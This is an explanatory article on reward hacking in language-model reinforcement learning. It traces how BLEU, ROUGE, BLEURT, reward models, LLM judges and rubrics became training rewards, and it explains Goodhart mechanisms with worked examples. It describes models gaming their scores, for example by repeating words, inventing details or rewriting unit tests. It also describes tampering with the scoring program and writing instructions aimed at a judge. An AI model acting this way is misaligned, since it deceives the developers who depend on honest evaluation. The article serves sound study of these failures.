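# Reward hacking in language-model reinforcement learning: how evaluation metrics used as rewards are gamed

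## What is a reward in language-model training, and what does it mean to hack it?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces some behaviour, a scoring procedure gives that behaviour a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned to write fluently by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Reward hacking is a failure in which the reward increases but the quality the designers wanted does not.

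Suppose a model summarises local news in at most twelve words. For each article, a journalist has written a reference summary that the model never sees. A scoring program gives the model's summary one point for every word that also occurs in the reference. This rule looks reasonable, since a summary that shares many words with a good one is often good. For one article, the reference is "The council voted on Tuesday to build a river flood wall."

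### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a list of probabilities, so the same prompt gives different answers on different tries. The training loop depends on that variety. It starts with a prompt, here the article and an instruction to summarise it. The policy produces several answers, and the scoring program marks each one. Suppose it produces these four:

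| Answer | Reward | Gap to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors have approved a barrier to protect the town from flooding. | 3 | −5.25 |
| The council will build a flood wall after a vote on Tuesday. | 9 | +0.75 |
| The council voted on Tuesday to reject a flood wall. | 9 | +0.75 |
| The council the council the flood wall the river the flood wall. | 12 | +3.75 |

An update then changes the model's weights to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, roughly in proportion to how far each answer's reward is from the average. The slightly changed model then generates answers to another prompt, and the process repeats for thousands of rounds.

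The string of repeated words scores higher than the journalist's own summary would, because that reference summary has only eleven words and can score at most eleven points. At the start of training, such strings are rare and appear only by accident, but each time one appears, the update makes similar strings slightly more likely. The policy isn't given the reference, so it can't copy it. Training can still raise the probability of words that references tend to contain, such as "the" and the article's main nouns, and the scoring rule doesn't limit how often they are repeated. Meanwhile, the first answer, which is accurate and reads well, becomes rarer.

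Language-model research mostly uses two algorithms for this. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) compares each answer's reward with a second network's prediction and limits how far one update can move the policy's probabilities. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, as in the table.

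Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts language-model training with reinforcement learning in video games and control problems. In those settings, the agent starts from random behaviour and often receives a reward at every step, and researchers treat the reward as a fixed part of the environment. A language model starts out competent and usually receives one score for its whole answer, from a procedure that its developers chose or built. That score does not show why the answer received it.

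Reinforcement learning is attractive because nobody has to write the ideal answer. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given examples, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell better answers from worse ones.

### Where the score comes from

Word overlap began as an evaluation metric, a procedure that scores answers to measure how good a model is. It became a reward only when researchers used its scores to train models. Training today uses four main sources of reward.

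A reward model is a language model retrained to score an answer with a single number. Developers train it on choices between pairs of answers, made by people or by another AI system. For the news summariser, people would choose between two summaries of the flood-wall article. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's output as the reward.

An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt such as "grade this summary from 1 to 10". It needs no retraining and replaces human graders. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the target of training then becomes one model's approximation of human values, along with that model's blind spots and biases about language.

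A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading responses to a particular prompt. For the flood-wall article, it might assign five points for stating that the council approved the wall and two for giving the correct day. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met.

A verifier is a program that checks a model's answer, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a result with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Using its score as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name Lambert dates to work on the Tülu 3 model in autumn 2024. The score does not depend on anyone's taste, but it covers only what the program checks. Wang and colleagues observe that when a verifier checks only the final answer, it ignores the steps behind it, so a guess can earn the same reward as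 a derivation.

Developers mix these sources. In Lambert's account of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the last stage of training combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general requests.

The developers of the summariser want readers to learn what the council did. No program can easily measure that for every answer, so each of these scores is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developers want. To check whether the proxy still reflects that quality, researchers need a gold score, which is the best available measure of true quality and is kept out of training. Here, the gold score could be marks from careful readers.

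### Learning a reward from pairs of answers

People are inconsistent when they give marks out of ten and somewhat steadier when they choose between two answers. RLHF therefore collects choices and works backwards to a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and r(x, y) is the number that the reward model gives to answer y. The left side is the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. The function σ converts the difference in reward into a probability, which is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when y₁'s reward is one point higher, and about 0.95 when it is three points higher.

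To train the reward model, developers adjust its weights so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. They maximise the average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the collected pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the other. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a hundred points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT model, sets a zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by its human labellers average zero.

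The formula assumes that one number per answer can account for people's choices. If one group of readers wants the date and another wants the cost, the reward model's scores will be a compromise between the two preferences. The training data also limits the model. If every pair consisted of two ordinary summaries, the model's score for "the council the council the flood wall" is an extrapolation from very different text.

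### The RLHF objective

That second limit is one reason why RLHF does not simply maximise the reward. The standard objective subtracts a penalty:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

π is the policy, and π₀ is the model at the start of reinforcement learning. E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward over prompts x from the training set and the policy's answers y. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that π₀ would rarely produce. The developers set β, the penalty per unit of divergence.

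The InstructGPT paper, which used PPO, applies the penalty at every token to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) adds that the penalty keeps answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

How much protection this gives depends heavily on β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective's exact solution, in which the ideal policy assigns each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Suppose the summariser's starting model writes twelve-point word strings once in a million answers and nine-point summaries once in a hundred. With β at 0.5, the nine-point summaries remain about 25 times as common as the strings after training. With β at 0.1, the strings outnumber them by about a billion to one. The two are equally common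 when β is about 0.33. Designers of real systems don't know these quantities in advance, and the penalty applies to every kind of departure from the starting model, so a high β also holds back improvements that readers would welcome.

### What counts as hacking

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues put reward hacking on the agenda of AI safety research and listed it among five problems they thought ready for experiment. Google Research, announcing the paper in *bringing precision to ai safety* (2016), called most discussion of AI risk at the time "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper's running example was an office-cleaning robot, which can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more mess if it is rewarded for the amount it cleans up. Amodei, Olah and colleagues also argued against treating each case as one designer's mistake,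 because some causes are general. These include imperfect observation of the goal and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once it becomes a target.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave a formal definition six years later. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, such that the proxy ranks π′ above π while the true reward ranks π above π′. For the summariser, suppose π writes summaries that score nine points for overlap and π′ writes word strings that score twelve. Readers prefer π, so the overlap score is hackable. Under this definition, hackability is a property of the scoring rule and the available policies, so it exists before any training.

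Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, define hacking by behaviour instead. A model has "hacked" if it takes a high-scoring action that its developers or users did not intend, even if nothing got worse. A summariser that works the word "council" into every sentence without harming the sense would count as hacking, though readers might not mind. To cover both cases, reward hacking, or gaming, can be defined as raising the proxy reward without the intended quality or at its expense. None of these definitions requires a model to know that a score exists. A model can learn to repeat "the council" without planning to, because the update raises the probability of whatever scored well.

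### Mistakes and neighbouring terms

The third answer in the table, in which the council rejects the wall, is false but earned nine points. It is still an ordinary mistake, because writing "build" instead of "reject" would have earned a tenth point. The reward therefore weakly discourages the error, and better training on the same score should make it rarer. Amodei and colleagues make a similar distinction between harm from a wrong objective and harm from poor data or a model too limited to learn the task.

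The same sort of false statement can also be a hack. Suppose an article gives no date, but many of the journalist's references include the words "on Tuesday". If a ten-word summary has room for two more words, adding an invented "on Tuesday" doesn't lower the score and sometimes raises it by two points. More training on this score will produce more invented dates. Readers often can't tell which kind of error an answer contains from its text alone; they also need to know what the scoring rule rewarded. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a test around such a case. A file that should hold an article to summarise is empty, and the prompt mentions that the grading code checks only loosely for an answer in the right format. They count the model as gaming the task if it submits an invented summary that passes and does not mention the missing text.

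Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold score falls. Early on, the summariser may climb from three points to nine by naming the council, the wall and the day, and readers' marks rise with the reward. Between nine and twelve points, readers' marks collapse. Skalse and colleagues draw this pattern as typical of optimising a hackable proxy. Hacking is something the policy does, and it can happen without this turning point, for instance when the reward climbs and the gold score never moves.

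Specification gaming is a broader term than reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was meant to learn to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead. They attribute the problem to the task specification, in which they include the training environment and any bugs in it, rather than to the learning algorithm. A surprising solution is not always specification gaming. The Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised experts, but it was an excellent move. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way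 to distinguish such solutions from specification gaming.

Specification gaming can also occur outside training. Suppose a user tells a trained summariser that a program will accept any text containing ten given words, and the model returns only a list of those words. No reward is involved, but some authors call this reward hacking too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some people reserve the term for exploits during training, while others use it for any exploit of an evaluation.

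Reward tampering means interfering with the scoring mechanism itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide it into tampering with the reward function and tampering with the information that reaches it. A summariser with access to the computer's files could tamper with the function by editing the scoring program to always return twelve, or with the information by passing the program a stolen copy of the reference while giving readers something else.

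Researchers disagree about how tampering relates to reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues define tampering to exclude gaming of an intact reward function. Skalse and colleagues count it as a special case of reward hacking and call the boundary somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise every act of tampering. The difference still matters to an engineer, because write-protecting the scoring program would prevent the edit but would not stop "the council the council" from scoring twelve points.

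## How did evaluation metrics become training rewards?

The word-overlap score for the news summariser is a simplified version of two real metrics, BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU dates from 2002 and became the usual measure for machine translation. ROUGE followed a year or two later and became the usual measure for automatic summaries. Both compare a model's text with a reference that a person wrote. They give the same result every time and cost almost nothing to run, whereas human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers at first used the metrics mainly to compare finished systems.

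### How BLEU and ROUGE count overlap

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. BLEU combines the overlap for runs of one to four words:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that appear in the reference, counting each n-gram at most as many times as it appears there. The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate. Without this penalty, a model could score well by writing only the few words most likely to appear in the reference.

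ROUGE-2 measures recall, the share of the reference's pairs of consecutive words that also appear in the candidate. ROUGE-1 does the same for single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Papers often report an F-score, which combines recall with precision.

For the reference "The council voted on Tuesday to build a river flood wall", the four earlier answers score as follows:

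| Answer | BLEU | ROUGE-2 (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors have approved a barrier to protect the town from flooding. | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| The council will build a flood wall after a vote on Tuesday. | 0 | 4 of 10 |
| The council voted on Tuesday to reject a flood wall. | 0.54 | 6 of 10 |
| The council the council the flood wall the river the flood wall. | 0 | 2 of 10 |

The limit on repeated n-grams keeps the word string from ranking first. But the false summary now ranks first on both metrics, because it copies the reference's phrasing up to the one word that reverses the meaning. The accurate second answer gets a BLEU of zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Researchers avoid this by pooling the counts over a whole test set or adding a small constant to them, but the false summary would still rank first.

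### Training on the test metric

By 2015, many text generators were neural networks trained to predict the next word. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) identified two mismatches between this training and how the networks were used and judged. During training, the network always saw the correct preceding words, but in use it had to continue from its own, so one early error could spoil the rest of the sentence. They called this exposure bias. The second mismatch was that training raised the probability of each next word, while published comparisons scored the whole text with BLEU or ROUGE.

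Tuning a system on its target metric was already standard practice for statistical translation systems, the generation before neural networks, as Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, recall. Neural networks made this harder. Ordinary training needs to know how the score changes when the weights change slightly, and BLEU changes only in jumps, when one word replaces another. Reinforcement learning gets around this with an identity:

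∇ E[ r(y) ] = E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The gradient of the average reward is the direction to move the weights to raise that average fastest. The policy-gradient formula differentiates only the policy's log-probabilities and uses the metric r(y) as a plain number that multiplies the result. Any procedure that outputs a number can therefore be a reward.

The practical obstacle was the number of possible texts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sentences, and a network that starts by choosing words at random almost never produces one that earns a reward. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with ordinary next-word training. They then applied reinforcement learning to the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it backwards to the whole sentence.

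ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 with ordinary training to 16.22 on headline generation, and BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-to-English translation. A rival method that exposed the network to its own words during training, without using a metric, reached 20.12 BLEU, so not all of the translation gain required BLEU as a reward.

In the headline-generation experiment, the model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the model with ordinary training. Ranzato and colleagues took this as evidence that researchers should train on whichever metric they will use at test time. The result can also be read as a warning that a higher ROUGE score may not mean better headlines. If the headlines had simply improved, BLEU, which also measures overlap, should have risen too, or at least not fallen by more than a quarter.

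### Higher ROUGE and less readable summaries

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) asked human readers to judge machine-written summaries. They trained a network on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with a reference summary, and then continued training it with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the network wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always choosing the most likely word. They updated the network by comparing the sampled summary's score with the other summary's score instead of with an average.

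They also tested a mixed objective that combined the reward with the ordinary next-word loss. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
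| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone produced the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores, but readers rated them lowest for both relevance and readability. The most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary of a Formula 1 report begins with two good sentences copied from the article, then breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the summary produced by ordinary training scored 41.58. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length.

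The mixed objective fixed the prose because next-word training penalises text that no journalist would write. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect, but neither term measures factual accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the same report includes the nonsensical claim that the driver Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", yet it scored higher than the summary from ordinary training.

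The paper's abstract includes a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and a finding that people judged the model's summaries to be of higher quality, but these results come from two different models. The model that scored 41.16 was the one readers liked least.

*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with two other rewards, one for covering the salient content and one for entailment (whether the summary follows logically from its source). Human evaluators rated the combined model above an earlier summariser on both relevance and readability.

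### Did the reward cause the gains?

In translation, training on the metric did less damage, but its benefit was harder to detect. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes using reinforcement learning on sentence-level BLEU to refine models that had already been trained in the ordinary way. For English to French, this raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. But when people who knew both languages graded 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6, the average grade went from 4.46 without the refinement to 4.44 with it. The paper suggests that the sample may have been too small, that the gain in BLEU may have been too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match translation quality. Google's team left reinforcement learning out of its later experiments on production data because it was unsure that the refinement helped.

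Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward had caused even the BLEU gains. They trained a German-to-English system with a BLEU reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward carries no information about quality, and its average effect in the identity above is zero. But training draws only a few samples, mostly words to which the model already assigns high probability, and a positive reward makes each sampled word more likely. The most likely words therefore tend to become even more likely, regardless of their quality. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, and a more peaked model can score better on BLEU without having learned anything from the reward. In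 their simulations, reinforcement learning made the correct word the model's top choice only if that word had started in second place. In about half of the real cases where the model's top choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower. They conclude that the improvement "may partially result from reward-independent factors".

*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) repeated the comparison in two settings. In the first, the reward came from the same collection of TED talks the model had already trained on, and no method gained much more than half a BLEU point. In the second, the model had trained on a different collection and had to adapt to the talks. A BLEU reward raised its score from 20.35 to as much as 27.08, while a constant reward brought no notable improvement. Kiegeland and Kreutzer conclude that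 the reward matters when it contains something the model has not yet learned, and that Choshen and colleagues had tested a case with little left to learn.

The second setting is strong evidence that a reward can steer a translation model. Neither paper shows whether readers would have preferred the translations, because both measured success in BLEU, which was also the reward. The dispute matters for reward hacking because a model can learn to exploit a score only if that score actually steers training. In summarisation the score evidently did, since switching from ROUGE-L to ROUGE-2 changed the length of the summaries.

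### Metrics that learn from human ratings

If BLEU was the weak point, the natural next step was a better metric. Shu and colleagues note that BLEU can give similar scores to a sentence and to a version with its phrases reordered. Where the wording differs from the reference, it also can't distinguish a harmless synonym from an error that reverses the meaning. They cite work from 2020 which found that, among the best translation systems, the correlation between automatic metrics and human judgement often fell to zero or below.

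*BLEURT* (2020) introduced a learned metric that takes a candidate text and a reference and returns a single number predicting how people would rate the candidate. It is built on BERT, a Google language model that reads text rather than generating it. The model first learned to predict several existing scores, including BLEU, on synthetic sentence pairs, and then trained on human ratings of translations from an annual competition. It achieved the best results at the time on three years of that competition's test for metrics.

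A year later, Shu and colleagues used BLEURT as a reward. They asked whether training on it would improve translations or teach the model to find meaningless text that BERT happened to score highly. For each sentence, their system generated ten candidate translations, then raised the probability of the one BLEURT scored highest relative to the one it scored lowest.

In Shu and colleagues' experiments, BLEURT scores rose by 11% to 80% in four language pairs, while BLEU fell in three of them. The largest fall was for Japanese to English, from 28.81 to 20.75, which would have looked like failure a few years earlier. When the researchers examined 40 translations on which the two metrics strongly disagreed, they judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse.

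Blind comparisons by crowd workers were less favourable. Across three language pairs, the BLEURT-trained model won 24% of comparisons with the original model on adequacy (whether the meaning is right) and lost 22%. On fluency, it won 21% and lost 21%. On coverage (how much of the content survives), it won 23% and lost 17%, a lead of roughly nine comparisons out of only about 150. The BLEU-trained model had a wider lead over the original on adequacy, 26% to 16%, but lost to the BLEURT-trained model in direct comparisons.

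These results fit Shu and colleagues' claim that the model had not simply learned to produce nonsense. The evidence that it translated better is thin, and an 80% gain in the score clearly did not mean a comparable gain for readers. They also found a weakness in the metric, BLEURT. Two translations they constructed differed only in which wrong surname they gave a basketball player, yet received widely different scores.

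### From metrics to reward models, judges, rubrics and tests

BLEURT needs a reference for every output. That suits translation, but a request for advice or a poem has many good answers, and some requests call for a refusal. The reward model used in RLHF scores outputs without a reference.

This idea came from a different line of research. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces it to 2017 work on games and robotics. It was then applied to text summarisation in 2020 and to general instructions with InstructGPT. He notes that the InstructGPT paper doesn't refer to the earlier research on reinforcement learning for text generation or evaluate its reward model. The people who built reward models for chatbots had little contact with those who had long measured how well automatic scores agree with human judgement.

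Developers later turned to LLM judges because human choices are expensive to collect. Evaluation researchers were adopting these judges at about the same time to grade chatbots. Developers also began to split the single overall preference into rubrics, because it doesn't show what a grader liked. Gehrmann points out that rubric criteria resemble the narrow qualities, such as factual support, that specialised metrics had long measured. He reports that Google's developers list rubric-based scoring as part of the later training of Gemini 2.5. Experiments have since tested how well rubrics work as rewards.

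Developers now use rubrics and test suites both to evaluate models and to train them. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, grades answers against criteria that physicians wrote, and developers can use the same kind of criteria as a reward. A coding benchmark counts a problem as solved if the program passes its unit tests, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model for passing such tests. Faulty tests can therefore distort both a published score and a training run. For mathematics, Gehrmann observes that the reward is often little more than a comparison of the model's final answer with the known one. In these cases, training has gone back to matching text against a reference, though the text is now a short answer with few correct forms.

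BLEU has also returned as a training reward. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that, given good reference answers, BLEU agrees with human preferences on general instruction-following data about as well as strong reward models do. The method selects difficult instructions and trains on them using GRPO with BLEU as the reward. The resulting models were competitive with models trained on a reward model across four benchmarks, and human graders rated the two groups' answers as comparable. Good references are far easier to obtain now than in 2015 because a strong language model can write them. The result suggests that newer rewards have not always made older ones obsolete. It does not show that BLEU has become hard to game, since the reward models it matched can also be exploited.

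### The case that metrics and reward models are the same thing

Gehrmann argues that an evaluation metric and a reward model do the same job. Each takes generated text and returns a number for how good it is, and each is useful only so far as that number agrees with careful human judgement. Both can end up measuring surface features, such as length or a confident tone. Researchers read the metric's score, while a training algorithm uses the reward model's score to adjust the language model. He thinks the two research fields waste effort by working separately, and he supports this with a citation count and two small experiments.

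To count citations between the fields, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between fields, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to their own field. Keywords are a crude way to sort papers, but he found a similar divide when he sorted the citations by conference. The count shows that the fields are separate, and the experiments are meant to test whether either would gain from reading the other.

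The first experiment used the hard part of a reward-model benchmark for translation, where the scorer must pick which of two translations of a sentence human evaluators rated higher. The benchmark's creators had concluded that hard cases needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any metric built for translation. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, and compared it with the two best models on that test. Both are general-purpose language models, and the smaller has 32 billion parameters.

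| Percentage correct | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi clearly wins on translations into Chinese and nearly ties for first on translations into German. It comes last on both sets of translations into English, 18 points behind GPT-4o on those from Chinese. It averages 68% over the four columns, compared with about 72% for each of the large models. This supports a modest version of the claim, that a small, old, specialised metric can match or beat far larger models on part of their own benchmark, and that the benchmark's creators should have included one. It does not show that metrics judge translation better in general.

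The second experiment instead tested language models on a task from the metrics field, deciding whether an article supports its summary. A dedicated model reached a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.50 for the best of the language models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The dedicated model had the advantage of training on data from the same collection. Gehrmann also acknowledges that quirks in the human labels may explain part of the gap, and he mentions a similarly designed study in which LLM judges beat specialised models.

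### Why Gehrmann would still keep them apart

Despite this overlap, Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods without merging, and he rejects using one score in place of the other. His main reason is Goodhart's law. A learned score may match human preferences well on ordinary text but diverge from them on rare text, and optimisation can push a model towards producing the rare text. A metric used as the reward is then a poor measure of whether training worked.

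He also fears a monoculture in which every developer optimises for the same few benchmarks. Some differences between the two kinds of score are legitimate. A company's reward model has to reflect its policies on what its product should refuse, whereas a public metric needs a standard definition so that outsiders can compare systems.

Testing on unseen articles does not solve the problem. Paulus and colleagues measured ROUGE on articles that their model had never seen in training, and the score still rose while readability fell sharply. Unseen articles guard against memorised answers, but the model had learned to produce features that raise ROUGE scores on any article. The evaluation therefore needs a different scorer as well as unseen articles.

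Some translation researchers have adopted this rule. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) describes training with other learned metrics as rewards and uses BLEURT for a supplementary evaluation, on the grounds that it correlates well with human judgement and is independent of those rewards. Such independence is a matter of degree. BLEURT was trained partly to predict BLEU, and two metrics trained on the same human ratings can make the same mistakes, so a model that exploits one may also score well on the other.

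## Why does a good metric stop measuring quality once it is optimised?

Researchers had used ROUGE to compare summarisers for more than a decade when they found that training on ROUGE-L alone raised scores but made summaries less readable. The economist Charles Goodhart had described this kind of failure in monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version usually quoted, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities.

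Neither wording explains how the collapse happens. There are several mechanisms. Under one, true quality keeps rising for as long as optimisation continues, while under others it can fall below where it started.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects, which often occur together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies this classification to reward models.

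Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If tired raters mislabel some pairs of summaries, a reward model trained on their labels will score some summaries higher than they deserve. The summary with the top score is probably better than average, but it also probably benefited from these errors and isn't as good as its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it seemingly the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to deal with, because a designer who knows how noisy the scores are can adjust for it. The adjustment gives a more accurate estimate of quality, but it doesn't change which summary ranks first if all the scores are equally noisy.

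In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike any used to check the proxy. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues saw InstructGPT-style models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve. Or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may itself change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

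Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and quality are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise quality. For example, informative answers tend to be long because they contain more facts. A reward model may therefore learn to reward length, which the policy can increase by padding its answers without adding facts. This differs from extremal Goodhart because padding doesn't improve answers even at lengths the reward model saw in training. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades in the register, which raises the pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, a coding model that rewrites its own unit tests can pass more of them without improving its code.

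Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A language-model counterpart would be a policy that learns how its LLM judge reacts and writes text addressed to it, such as an instruction to award full marks. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies, and they warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models capable of them.

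### A rare exploit and a noisy score

The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model's weights. A larger n optimises the score more strongly.

A hypothetical model writes two kinds of answer. Ninety-nine in a hundred are ordinary answers whose proxy score equals their true quality. That quality follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and about two thirds of answers between −1 and 1. The other one in a hundred is an exploit, like the string of repeated words about the flood wall, with a proxy score of 10 and a true quality of −2.

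| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of at least one exploit | Mean proxy score of the winner | Mean true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 7.3 | −0.35 |
| 1000 | over 99.9% | 10 | −2 |

With ten draws, about 90% of batches contain no exploit, and the best ordinary answer in them has an average quality of 1.54. In the other 10%, the selected answer is an exploit with a quality of −2, which brings the overall average down to 1.2. Average quality peaks at about 13 draws and is back at its starting level by about 80. The proxy score rises throughout, with its largest jump, from 2.3 to 7.3, over the same range in which quality falls sharply.

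An ordinary check of the proxy would not reveal the problem, because the proxy would rank two randomly drawn answers correctly about 98% of the time.

Optimising the proxy still improves true quality when its flaw is random noise instead of a rare exploit. Suppose every answer's true quality again follows a standard normal distribution, and its proxy score is that quality plus an independent normal error with the same spread. This proxy ranks only 75% of random pairs correctly, but for n = 10, 100 and 1000, the answer with the highest proxy score has a mean true quality of 1.1, 1.8 and 2.3. Its mean proxy score is 2.2, 3.5 and 4.6.

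Quality rises at half the proxy's rate because of a formula that Gao and colleagues use for regressional Goodhart. When quality and error both average zero,

E[ quality | score = s ] = s · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, the fraction is one half. If the error had three times the variance of quality, the fraction would be a quarter, and further optimisation would still improve quality, but by less. Gao and colleagues conclude that such noise can't have been the only fault in their reward models, because gold scores eventually fell in their experiments. They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart.

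A proxy's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave under optimisation. The proxy that gets 98% of pairs right leads to the worst answers because its few errors are among the answers it scores highest, which are the ones selected.

### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, they become rare very fast. In a heavy-tailed one, the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). Financial returns are a common example.

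If a proxy's error is independent of quality and light-tailed, a very high score usually reflects both quality and error. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality, a very high score usually reflects a very large error on an answer of ordinary quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form) depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

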